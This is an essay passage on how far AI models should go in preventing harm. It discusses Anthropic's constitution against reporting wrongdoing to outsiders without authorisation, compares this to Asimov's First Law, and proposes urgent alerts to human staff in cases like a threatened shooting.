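Anthropic made a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude is to take special responsibility for harm that it causes, while its role puts many limits on intervening in harms that nobody has asked it to address. Claude is absolutely prohibited from helping with an attack using biological weapons, but it has no equally absolute duty to prevent one. Anthropic also wanted Claude, for now, to essentially rule out reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it did not think Claude's judgement was good enough and mistakes could have serious consequences.

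Both companies have in effect kept the first half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, and removed most of the second, which forbids it to allow harm through inaction. A model usually has less context than a human investigator and cannot visit the user or question the neighbours. If it misreads a certain kind of story as a threat, it may make the same mistake in thousands of conversations. Someone could also deceive it into reporting an enemy.

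These are good reasons to leave the decision to people, as long as they see the serious cases in time. Suppose a user writes that he has a loaded gun and is leaving for his former wife's house. If human reviewers take six hours to reach the conversation, the model's plea for him to stop may be the only attempt to prevent a killing. The developer could let the model send an urgent alert to staff on duty at all hours, who would decide whether to call the police. The model's mistakes would then do less harm, because a false alarm would take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.
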